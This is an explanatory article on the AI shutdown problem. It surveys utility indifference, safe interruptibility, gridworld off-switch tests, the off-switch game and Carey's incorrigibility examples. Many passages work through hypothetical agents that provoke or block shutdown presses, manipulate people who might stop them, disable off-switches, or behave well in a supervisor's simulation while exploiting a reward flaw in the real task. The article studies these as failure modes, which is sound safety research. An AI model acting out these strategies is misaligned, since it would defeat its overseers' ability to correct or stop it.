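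Elsewhere in the thread, a reader, Squark, listed the assumptions behind the shutdown problem, including that designers can formally describe a condition such as "shut down when the button is pressed". Soares agreed that the list was roughly right. When somebody asked whether a "corrigibility module" could guard against unsafe AIs in general, Yudkowsky said no, because the methods published so far needed a utility function that could refer to external objects like the button, and that reference might fail if the AI changed how it represents the world. Armstrong's counterexample shows that the exact choice of what "the button" refers to matters even in a three-step model.

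lackofcheese had asked how the design would extend beyond those three steps. Soares's tentative answer was to add a separate correction for every partial history of actions and observations. lackofcheese also asked what would happen if the agent couldn't calculate its counterfactual expectations exactly. Small random errors might be harmless, but systematic ones could give it a reason to cause or prevent presses.

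Soares agreed that it was "weird/brittle" for the utility function to depend on one particular agent's expectations. He worried about a second agent that maximised the same function, including the first agent's expectations. He didn't have time to work out how the second agent might exploit the first one's mistakes, but a simple example shows one way. Suppose the first agent expected normal work to be worth 10, the second discovers that it is worth only 2, and U_S gives 3 for shutting down. The second agent scores 2 + 3 = 5 if nobody presses the button, but 3 + 10 = 13 if somebody does, because the compensation still uses the old estimate. It would therefore give up almost 8 units to provoke a press. If the first agent had expected 2 and the true value were 10, the second agent would give up as much to prevent a press.

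## Did conditioning on a rare random event solve the problem?

Armstrong's original 2010 version of utility indifference includes a component that the formula in the 2015 *Corrigibility* paper left out. The shutdown signal has a tiny chance of failing, and when it gets through, the agent receives the utility it would have expected if the signal had failed. This removes the incentive to build the button-pressing arm, but the agent will take ruinous bets and has a reason to interfere with people who might stop it by other means.

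### A detonator that might not work

Armstrong's 2010 report, also titled *Utility indifference*, begins with a guard who sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint of defection. An AI that wanted to defect would normally deal with the guard first. Armstrong proposed connecting the detonator to a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. When the guard presses, X nearly always comes out as 1 and the explosives go off. Very rarely, it comes out as 0 and nothing happens. The designer leaves the AI's utility function u alone except in worlds where X is 1, which now get the value

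v = u − U(E1) + U(E0)

Here E is a set of possible worlds with the same history up to X. U(E1) is the expected utility of the worlds in E where X is 1, and U(E0) is the expected utility of those where X is 0. An explosion is therefore worth as much to the AI as a dud would have been.

In an example from Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an AI that tries to take over has a 2 per cent chance of failing if it also has to control the guard, and a 1 per cent chance if it ignores the guard. Success is worth 100 and failure 0, so controlling the guard scores 98. Ignoring the guard would normally score close to 0, because the guard will press the detonator, but with the new utility function it scores 99. The AI therefore leaves the guard alone, and the guard can blow it up.

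The designer doesn't have to understand u to do this. Armstrong points out that anyone who knew exactly what utility the AI assigned to defection would simply set that utility to zero or minus infinity.

Armstrong first thought of comparing all the worlds where X is 1 with all the worlds where it is 0. The philosopher Nick Bostrom found the flaw in this. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds: two where X is 0, with utilities 2 and 0, and two where X is 1, both with utility 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction adds 1 to each world where X is 1. If the AI then learns something that rules out the second world of each pair, it compares 2 with 1 and is no longer indifferent. Grouping worlds by their history fixes this. The first world of each pair goes in one group and the second in another, so the correction is 2 in the first group and 0 in the second, and the values match whatever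 the AI learns before X.

The report recommends a quantum event partly because its probability stays constant. Also, if the AI worked out in advance that X could not be 0, the correction would require dividing zero by zero.

### Early objections

Readers of the 2010 post anticipated much of the later debate. One described an agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges to die if it loses. If dying is worth as much as surviving, and the agent survives only when it wins, then dying seems to be worth as much as winning, which is the same trick as the button-pressing arm. Armstrong replied that the agent can only set off the detonator. By then the ticket has already lost, whether X is 1 or 0, so the agent gets the utility of having lost and survived because the explosives failed. The reader agreed and withdrew the objection.

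Another reader pointed out that the modified AI acts as if it were certain that X will be 0, so a designer could get the same behaviour by changing its beliefs. Armstrong preferred to change its utility function, because an AI with a planted false belief might work out that humans had tampered with it. The reader then questioned how much the design would achieve, since the AI would still avoid alarming the guard, who might phone the power plant or press some other button. It would seem cooperative until it could survive every countermeasure, so ignoring the explosives would make little difference. Armstrong conceded that the difference might be small, but thought the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

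In a later discussion, *Utility indifference 2010 by FHI researcher*, readers asked why an AI that didn't mind exploding wouldn't blow itself up. Armstrong answered that it would need some other reason, such as somebody offering it a dollar to press the detonator. Another reader warned that an AI that plans as if the explosives are duds might be running an unstable nuclear reactor when they go off, which would make the button too dangerous to press. Armstrong agreed and said the method was "nothing like a complete solution".

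### The infinite improbability drive

In 2014 Fallenstein compared Armstrong's design with the formula in the *Corrigibility* paper. In the notation used for that formula, a version of the 2010 design is:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, or if the signal fails

U = U_S + f(a1) if somebody presses it and the signal gets through

f(a1) = E[U_N | pressed, signal fails; a1] − E[U_S | pressed, signal gets through; a1]

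The U_S terms cancel as before. If p is the chance of a press, what remains is

E[U; a1] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a1] + p × E[U_N | pressed, signal fails; a1]

The second expectation is the important change. For cases where the button is pressed, it uses what happens when someone presses the button and the press has no effect, whereas the 2015 formula uses what happens when nobody presses it.

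Fallenstein tested both formulas on an agent that can buy a lottery ticket and build a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. Suppose normal work is worth 10, the ticket costs 1, and it has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning 1,000,000. The device leaves the button unpressed only if the ticket wins, so under the 2015 formula the agent values the plan at 1,000,009. It acts as if it could make the ticket win by arranging for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. Yudkowsky called this an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

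Under Armstrong's version, the cases where the button is pressed are ones in which the ticket has lost, whether or not the signal fails. These cases are worth 9, and the tiny chance of a win brings the plan's value to about 9.1, so the agent keeps its money. The arm in the coin example fails in the same way, because the agent scores 10 on heads and 0 on tails, an average of 5 with or without the arm.

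This depends on the signal's failure being independent of everything else. If the agent can influence the signal, it can make sure somebody presses the button and then block the signal only if the ticket wins. The signal then fails after a press only when the ticket wins, so the plan is worth 1,000,009 again. Fallenstein therefore assumed that the chance of failure is the same whatever the agent does and whatever else it observes. Under that assumption, Fallenstein couldn't see how to build the drive, but wasn't sure whether anyone could prove it impossible.

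In the construction example, the agent still leaves out the halt routine because it plans as if the shutdown signal will fail. Armstrong had expected an indifferent AI to build indifferent successors, since it would have no reason to want them to care about something it didn't.

### A bet with a businessperson

Fallenstein then found a different way to ruin the agent. Suppose the signal has a 1 in 10^100 chance of failing and the agent owns assets worth 100. The agent offers a businessperson a bet in which it will make sure somebody presses its shutdown button. The businessperson gets everything the agent owns if the signal gets through, and pays the agent ten times that amount if it fails.

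The businessperson accepts because they expect to gain 100 almost for certain. The agent also favors the deal, because when the button is pressed it counts only the worlds where the signal fails, and in those it ends up with 1,100. The signal gets through, and the agent loses everything and shuts down.

Independence doesn't help here, because the agent knows the odds of the signal failing and doesn't need to change them. It accepts the bet because its utility function gives no weight to what it loses when the signal gets through. To make the bet, it also has to cause a press, which violates requirement 3. Fallenstein looked at a variant that avoids conditioning on impossible events and found that it gives the agent an incentive to offer the same deal.

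In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) treat this property, which they call effective disbelief, as something a designer might want. An agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, since the bet can't affect its reward on heads. It therefore behaves as if it were certain the coin will land tails. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this equivalence holds for any event the agent can't influence.

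Their example is a robot that gives out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for serving drinks to people who have one. When the robot decides without asking for ID, humans check 1 per cent of its decisions, correct any mistakes and penalise the robot for them. An ordinary reward-maximising robot gives everybody a wristband, because this earns it 0.99 per person, compared with about 0.5 for giving them only to people who look old enough. A robot whose reward counts only when a human checks acts as if a human will check everybody, and gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults. This works when the robot can't tell in advance whom the humans will check and nobody offers it a bet on the checks. If it knew that nobody would check a particular person, its reward would give it no reason to treat that person correctly.

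### Taylor's subagent

In 2016 Armstrong returned to the method in *Double indifference is better indifference*. In the comments, Taylor asked whether the agent could still "gerrymander" probability, meaning raise its score by arranging for presses to happen in some situations and not others.

Taylor's first example had an agent that receives between 1 and 10 units of resources, each amount equally likely, and can then press a button that switches its goal from paperclips to staples. It makes one object per unit. If its score is the average of its expected paperclips given that the button is unpressed and its expected staples given that it is pressed, the agent scores highest by pressing only when it gets 10 units. The expected numbers are then 5 paperclips and 10 staples, for a score of 7.5 instead of 5.5. Armstrong replied that this was a different method. With compensation, the agent gets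 the same expected utility whether or not it presses, for each amount of resources, so it gains nothing by pressing.

Taylor then changed the example so that the agent couldn't see the amount of resources. The agent builds a subagent and goes to sleep for the rest of the game. The subagent receives the resources, which can only make paperclips, and can press the button that switches the original agent's goal to staples. It can also make 42 staples. If it never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average. Taylor compared this with a subagent that presses the button when it gets 5 units or fewer. When that subagent doesn't press, it has between 6 and 10 units and makes 8 paperclips on average. When it does press, it makes 42 staples, but Taylor calculated that compensation would reduce the value of those cases to 8. The whole plan would then be worth 8, so the agent would prefer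 the subagent that sometimes presses the button.

Armstrong called this "my punishment for being sloppy with definitions". The post had described the compensation as based on the case where the goal doesn't change. Taylor took that to mean nobody presses the button, but Armstrong meant that somebody presses it and the change fails. In those cases the subagent has between 1 and 5 units and makes 3 paperclips on average.

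| Basis for the compensation | Not pressed (6 to 10 units) | Pressed (1 to 5 units) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Somebody presses it and the change fails | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |

The alternative plan is therefore worth 5.5, the same as never pressing the button. Taylor's calculation was correct for the 2015 formula, which does condition on an unpressed button, but it didn't refute the 2010 design. The lottery objection from 2010 had failed for the same reason.

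In the same exchange, another commenter suggested a clearer way to describe the proposal. Somebody flips a coin after each press, and it comes up heads one time in a billion. The agent's goal changes only on tails, but the agent chooses its policy assuming heads. Taylor then worked out that an agent that builds a subagent and goes to sleep approximately maximises E[U_N | signal fails]. This equals E[U_N | do(signal fails)], because nothing earlier causes the failure, so learning that the signal fails and making it fail give the same expected value. The lottery device therefore doesn't work, because the agent learns nothing about the lottery by imagining a failed signal.

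It also explains the businessperson's bet, whose payout depends on the signal itself. As acknowledged in the discussion, the agent "will accept bets, at any odds" against its goal ever changing.

### Corrupting the estimator

Armstrong's post was about a different weakness. The compensation depends on expected values, which the agent calculates using its own estimator, the part that assigns probabilities. Armstrong had implicitly treated the estimator as fixed. An agent that can modify itself could replace it with one that gives a high estimate for the old goal and a low one for the new goal, and so receive more compensation when the goal changes.

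*Example of double indifference* illustrates this with a coin toss. The old goal is worth 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and the new goal is the reverse. The agent's goal is about to change, and its current estimator correctly treats the coin as fair. If it keeps this estimator, both goals have an expected value of 0.5, the compensation is 0, and its total is 0.5. If it switches to an estimator that is certain of heads, the old goal appears to be worth 1 and the new one 0, so the compensation is 1. Its total is then 1.5 according to its current estimator, so the agent makes itself certain of heads even though it knows the coin is fair.

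A corrupted estimator leads to bad decisions, but the loss may be too small to stop the agent from corrupting it. Suppose the agent will later get the chance to pay 0.2 for a bet that returns 1 on tails, whichever goal it has. With the fair estimator, it accepts the bet and expects to gain 0.3, for a total of 0.8. With the corrupted estimator, it refuses the bet, but its total is still 1.5.

Armstrong's solution, double indifference, adds a second payment whenever the estimator changes. This cancels the compensation the agent expects from the new estimator and replaces it with what the old estimator would have calculated. In the coin example, the second payment is −1, which makes corrupting the estimator worth 0.5, the same as keeping it. If the later bet is available, keeping the fair estimator is worth 0.8 and corrupting it is still worth 0.5, so the agent protects its estimator. It can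 still upgrade to a more accurate one, because the payment cancels only the distortion in the compensation and leaves the benefits of better decisions.

An agent could exploit this payment by adopting the bad estimator early to collect the payment for switching back. Armstrong therefore made each payment subtract the later ones, so the agent can't profit from a planned series of changes. The definition isn't circular, because it refers only to later payments, but the sums still have to converge. They do if, for example, the utilities are bounded and only finitely many changes are possible. One reader wondered whether a "triple corrigibility" problem might come next.

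Armstrong also proved that the second reward is unnecessary if the agent's estimators are what the post calls sequentially unbiased. Roughly, this means that if the agent uses its current estimator to predict its later estimates, their average equals its current estimate. An agent that changes its estimates only in response to evidence would meet this condition, but one that can rewrite its estimator at will might not.

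### When the button doesn't go down

In May 2016 Taylor described two problems that remain even if the random event works perfectly. In Taylor's version, somebody rolls a three-sided die that the agent can't see. With a very small probability ε, a hidden mechanism stops the button from going down, however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability, another mechanism pushes the button down automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent maximises

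q × U_N if the die blocks the button

(1 − q) × U_S if the die forces it down

0 otherwise

The constant q is between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 gives a version of utility indifference. The die is a physical equivalent of the causal counterfactuals in Soares's 2014 repair. The blocked cases represent do(not pressed), and the forced cases represent do(pressed). In both cases, pushing or guarding the button makes no difference, so the agent has no reason to do so. It gathers resources and postpones important decisions until it sees whether the button has gone down. If q is below 1, it also has a reason to keep a halt routine.

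The first problem is that the agent accepts bad bets. Suppose the programmers are about to push the button and q is 0.5. Anyone else would expect the button to go down, but the agent counts only the blocked and forced cases, and weights them equally. If both utility functions value money the same way, it will accept a bet that loses 1 if the button goes down and wins 2 if it stays up. It values this bet at 0.5, although it will almost certainly lose.

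The second problem, which Taylor credited to Yudkowsky, concerns what people do when the button fails. Suppose there is an even chance that they will try to press it, and that if it doesn't go down, they will use bombs to stop the agent. With q close to 1, the agent optimizes almost entirely for the cases where the button is blocked. If normal work is worth 10 and a bombing reduces this to 0, leaving people alone is worth 5 on average. Manipulating them so that they won't use bombs might take 1 unit away from work, leaving 9, so the agent manipulates them. The die might block the button only once in a billion rolls, but the agent manipulates people in all the other cases too, because it has to act before it knows whether the button will work.

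This is close to what the reader had warned Armstrong about in 2010. The agent doesn't interfere with the button but does interfere with other ways of stopping it, because it plans for a world in which the button has failed. Taylor considered telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but thought this would be brittle and unrealistic. Both problems seemed to come from the agent ignoring almost all of the actual probability. Taylor suggested looking for a form of indifference without causal counterfactuals, but wasn't sure one existed.

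### Stratified indifference

Armstrong also recognised that it is strange to compare a successful attempt to change an AI's goal with a failed one. After a failed attempt, people would probably try again, try to shut the AI down, or panic because something so unlikely had happened. Armstrong wanted the AI to be indifferent between people choosing one goal and people choosing another, but comparing those cases directly brings back the infinite improbability drive.

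Suppose people are equally likely to choose goal U1 or goal U2, and the AI has a lottery ticket with a 0.1 chance of winning. If the ticket wins, the AI can use the money to raise the chosen goal to 1. If it loses, U1 stays at 0 and U2 at 0.5. Standard compensation gives the AI the expected value of U1 in cases where people choose U1, which is 0.1. If the AI arranges for people to choose U1 exactly when the ticket wins, that value rises to 1.

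Stratified indifference starts by considering what would happen if the AI took some default action, such as doing nothing. It groups the possibilities by the values that U1 and U2 would end up with, and records the probability that people would choose U1 in each group. When the AI evaluates another action, it uses the new values of U1 and U2 but keeps the old probabilities:

score for a group = P(U1 chosen by default) × new U1 + P(U2 chosen by default) × new U2

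In the lottery example, this gives:

| Outcome if the AI does nothing | Probability | Default chance of choosing U1 | Score for doing nothing | Score for manipulating the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket loses | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ticket wins, people choose U1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ticket wins, people choose U2 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.325 | 0.3 |

The manipulation affects only the last group. Without the manipulation, people there would have chosen U2, and U2 would have been worth 1. The AI makes them choose U1 instead, which leaves U2 at 0.5. The score still counts only U2, so manipulating the choice scores less than doing nothing.

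The method requires a default action, and the definition assumes that the utilities can take only a limited set of values. The AI has to work out how each outcome of the default action would change if it acted differently. An action's score depends on how the AI reaches the result as well as on the result. Armstrong gives an example in which doing nothing would leave U1 at 0.1 and U2 at 0.55, and people would be equally likely to choose either. Another action changes the values to 1 and 0.5 and reduces the chance that people choose U1 to 0.1. The lottery manipulation led to the same final situation, but this action scores 0.75, so the AI takes it. Armstrong thought this was right, because the AI should welcome the improvement in U1 and be indifferent to the change in what people are likely to choose.

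That indifference means the AI will change people's minds whenever doing so helps with something else. It also gets no credit for giving people accurate information that leads them to switch to the better goal, because the score still uses the probabilities from before they had the information. Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* describes this as a general drawback of indifference. An indifferent agent has no incentive either to manipulate or to preserve the process by which it learns its values. An agent that is uncertain about its values has an incentive to keep learning, but typically also has an incentive to influence what it learns. Armstrong tried to design a reward that would keep the first incentive and remove the second, but couldn't get it to work.

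## What did the interruptibility and off-switch theorems leave out?

In 2016, researchers proved a theorem for each of the two approaches that Armstrong compared, indifference and value learning. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong extended indifference to agents that learn by trial and error. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a robot can have a reason to preserve its off-switch if it is unsure what people want. Both papers appeared at established AI conferences. The critics discussed below accepted the proofs but argued about which agents the proofs apply to.

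### How interruptions distort learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes brought in. A robot that could reach its own shutdown mechanism might learn to disable it instead.

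The authors' solution is to make the interruption part of the agent. A rule, I, says when to interrupt (for example, I is 1 when the operator presses a button and 0 otherwise). A substitute policy says what the agent does in the meantime, such as stopping all movement. A number θ between 0 and 1 is the probability that the agent complies. Its behaviour is then a mixture:

interruptible policy = θ × I × (substitute policy) + (1 − θ × I) × (own policy)

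The agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule and any substitute policy, θ can rise to 1 over time while the agent's own policy still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted the agent again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from taking each action in each situation. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

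Q-learning target = reward + γ × (highest Q-value in the next situation)

Sarsa target = reward + γ × (Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next)

The discount factor γ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The paper's proof uses a world with two situations. In the first, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second. There it can earn another 1, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, earning 1 at every step is worth 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on), and earning 0.9 at every step is worth 1.8. If the operator always calls for an interruption in the second situation and the agent complies at least half the time, moving there is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa's target includes the forced action, so it learns this lower value and stays in the first situation, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning's target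 uses the best action in the second situation even when an interruption prevents the agent from taking it, so it still values the move at 2.

Sarsa needs only a small change. The modified version, Safe Sarsa, calculates its target with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the interruption forced.

These results describe long-run behavior and require bounded rewards and a finite environment in which every situation can be reached from every other. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, while exploring less and less. An agent that always complied with interruptions might never find out what some actions do, so θ, the probability that it complies, has to start below 1. Under one schedule proven sufficient, an agent that has been in a situation n times explores with probability c ÷ √n and complies with probability 1 − c′ ÷ √n,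 where c and c′ are greater than 0 and at most 1. If c′ is 1, the agent ignores one interruption in 10 on its 100th visit and one in 100 on its 10,000th. A smaller c′ makes the agent comply more reliably early on, but slows exploration in the places where people interrupt it.

That is an awkward property for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong point out that designers can avoid it by training the agent first and adding the override to the finished policy. The problem remains for agents that keep learning while people use them.

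### The "big red button"

The abstract mentions an operator pressing "the big red button", and newspapers took up the phrase. Wired reported that Google's "killswitch could prevent an AI uprising", and Newsweek that the button could save the world. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) calls this description misleading, because installing a kill switch is easy and the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. MIRI had also described the result more modestly, as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. Interruptibility was about people overriding an agent's everyday behaviour, rather than changing its goals as in utility indifference.

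Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the theorem doesn't cover the agents that worry him most. The method affects only what an agent learns after somebody has interrupted it. An AI that understands it must keep running to reach its goal can act on this before anyone has touched the button. If it also knew about the code that makes it interruptible, it would have no reason to keep that code. Yudkowsky describes the method as treating the agent as if it had received the reward it expected before the interruption. Neither Q-learning nor Safe Sarsa does this, but his objection doesn't depend on that detail.

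The paper gives a partial answer. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an ideal agent that no real computer could run. This agent has a list of every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate. It plans for the first one that fits its experience so far, and sometimes explores at random. They present this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

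This agent does plan ahead, but no environment on its list includes the interruptions, so it plans as if it will always carry out its own choices. It therefore has no motive to attack the button or to protect it. It might still take the button apart for materials, like the paperclip maker in V_V's objection to the 2014 designs, or start something dangerous that needs constant attention. The theorem shows that a very capable planner could fail to anticipate interruptions, but Yudkowsky's objection concerns planners that learn about the override and take it into account.

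*Safely Interruptible Agents* also assumes that the operator has written a correct reward function and wants to stop interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. In the shutdown problem, by contrast, U_N may be wrong. A safely interruptible agent with a bad reward function will still learn to pursue that function as well as it can, and will go back to pursuing it after each interruption.

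### Several agents learning at once

The 2016 theorem covers a single learner. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes interrupts his car by taking over and braking, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is very close, for fear of a collision. Bob's car learns that following too closely prevents the interruptions, and Adam ends up afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road. Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own wouldn't solve this, because each car also learns from what the other does.

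Their proof uses a simpler game in which two Q-learners, A and B, each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose B currently prefers 1 and chooses at random 20 per cent of the time. If A chooses 0, it has a 10 per cent chance of matching. If an operator forces B to choose 1 on 90 per cent of steps, A's chance falls to 1 per cent. A sees only its own choices and rewards, so what it learns about choosing 0 depends on how often the operator interrupts B.

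Agents that can see each other's choices avoid this problem. For agents that can't, El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a signal that alerts every agent when somebody interrupts one of them, so that they can all delete that step. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted steps is likely to introduce bias, and both papers link to the same example on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. If people interrupted only when an action led to a particular place, for instance, deleting those steps would teach the agent that the action never leads there. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that interruptions depend on the current situation and not on what happens next.

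"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" uses a weaker definition of safe interruptibility because agents that keep adapting to each other may never settle on an optimal policy. The new definition requires continued exploration and learning updates that don't depend on the interruptions. If the group could settle into several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions can still push it towards one of them.

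### The off-switch grid

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned safe interruptibility into a test that researchers could run. An agent on a small grid earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct route crosses a tile where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of being interrupted, which holds it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can instead take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the length of the direct route as 8 steps and the detour as 12, so the direct route earns 42 if the agent isn't interrupted and the detour earns 38. If the agent is interrupted, the direct route earns −100, which brings its average to −29. An agent that maximises reward therefore takes the detour and disables the interruption.

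Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its own behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theorem predicts, but this result required a change to the code. When the interruption replaced the agent's chosen move, left, with up, Rainbow had to learn from the move it actually made. If it had recorded the result under "left", it would have learned that going left gets it stuck, and the interruption would have become part of the environment again.

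Leike and colleagues say the relevant distinction is between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about a policy other than the one they follow, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show that this distinction doesn't predict which algorithms ignore interruptions. They tested four algorithms on a version of the off-switch grid and on a second grid from the same collection, where the agent can drink whisky for a small reward but then often moves at random. Virtual Sarsa uses the same update as Safe Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually occurred. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most.

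| Algorithm | Type | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Yes | No |

The agents that leave the switch alone also damage themselves by drinking whisky that scrambles their actions. They do both because they learn as if they will always carry out the actions they choose, so they ignore both operator overrides and the whisky's effects. A designer can sometimes get an agent to avoid both the switch and the whisky by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment, but has to know in advance which disturbances the agent should ignore.

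In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task, and stopped it if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw both in the simulation and in the real task, so the supervisor kept catching it. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and exploit the flaw in the real task. They argue that Q-learning is preferable here even though it gets less reward, because its behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

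The grids are still in use, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies them to language models. Leike and colleagues had cautioned that tests like these can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one.

### A robot that wants to be corrected

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a positive reason for a robot to preserve its off-switch. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that is. It can take an action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human allow it or press the off-switch. Switching off has a utility of 0.

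Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 0.3 chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth 10 | If the action is worth −20 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 7 |

Letting the human decide is best because the human stops only the harmful action. The robot would give up almost 6 units to keep the switch working, whereas an indifferent agent would give up nothing. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human's decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

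The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone depends on the human's decision carrying information. If the switch shut the robot down at random 30 per cent of the time, waiting to take an action worth 1 would be worth only 0.7, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. "The Off-Switch Game" compares a random shutdown to a lightning strike.

People also make mistakes, and the paper considers a human who sometimes chooses wrongly, especially when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

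σ² × (how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot)

The robot therefore has more reason to wait for a human when it is uncertain, and less when the human's supervision is unreliable. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off-switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

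### Carey's sign error

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty is well founded, so that it draws the right conclusions from the human's actions. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey examines what happens when programmers make a mistake. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the general framework behind the off-switch game.

In Carey's example, an AI can follow a safe plan worth 1 to the human or a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which and can advise the AI. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error in the AI's reward function, so that it values the bad version of the risky plan at 54. An AI with this error values the risky plan at 2 or more whatever the human advises, so it always takes that plan. The error coincides with the bad version 5 per cent of the time, which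 contributes −2.5 to the expected value for the human. The other cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the overall expected value is negative.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown at one point in the risky plan. The numbers in the last column refer to the requirements listed in the *Corrigibility* paper. Carey considers only the first four.

| Arrangement | What happens | Requirement violated |
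|---|---|---|
| The AI decides for itself whether to obey | With the sign error, it ignores the order | 1 |
| The programmers hard-code obedience, but the AI can go around the point where it would receive the order | With the sign error, it goes around | 2 and 4 |
| They also add a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when its reward function is correct, so nobody gains anything | 3 |
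| They make shutting down worth as much as continuing, but going around earns slightly more | With the sign error, it goes around | 2 and 4 |

In the second arrangement, the AI believes its plan is good, so it expects a shutdown order only if the human makes a mistake. It goes around to avoid even the small chance of a mistaken shutdown.

Two other versions work. In the first, the programmers hard-code obedience and the AI can't bypass the human, so the human can recommend the safe plan and order a shutdown if the AI takes the risky one. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The second makes shutdown worth as much to the AI as continuing. It works if bypassing the human slightly lowers the AI's payoff, so it depends on a small difference in payoff that the designers may not control.

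These cases are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot has correct beliefs about the human's utility given the evidence. An AI with the sign error has incorrect beliefs, and more evidence won't correct them because the AI interprets all of it through the faulty function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed misspecified models as future work. Carey thinks such mistakes are likely in practice, and argues that people need a shutdown button precisely for when the other safeguards have failed.

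Smitha Milli and colleagues had suggested that an AI check its own model by following human instructions for a trial period, and go on obeying if the model predicted them badly. Carey's counterexample is an AI that mistakenly treats two actions, one good and one bad, as the same. It sees the human repeatedly take the good action, concludes that it has predicted every choice correctly, and then takes the bad one for the rest of the game, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

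Carey proposes putting the shutdown function in a small module that programmers can verify separately. The AI would have a slight incentive to keep this module even if the rest of its design contained errors. He thinks the CIRL framework could probably describe such a system. His examples are therefore evidence against relying on uncertainty alone, but they don't rule it out as part of a solution.

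### When there is nothing left to learn

A correctly programmed robot can also lose its reason to defer. Suppose the robot in the two-outcome example has watched the human for long enough to reduce the chance of harm from 0.3 to 0.01. Acting without asking is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and letting the human decide is worth 9.9. The incentive to defer has fallen from 6 to 0.2. If asking takes up human time worth 0.3, the robot will act without asking. Once it is certain whether the action is harmful, it gains nothing from asking.

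Once an AI has learned everything it can about what people want, it learns nothing new when they try to stop it, so it no longer has a reason to let them. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

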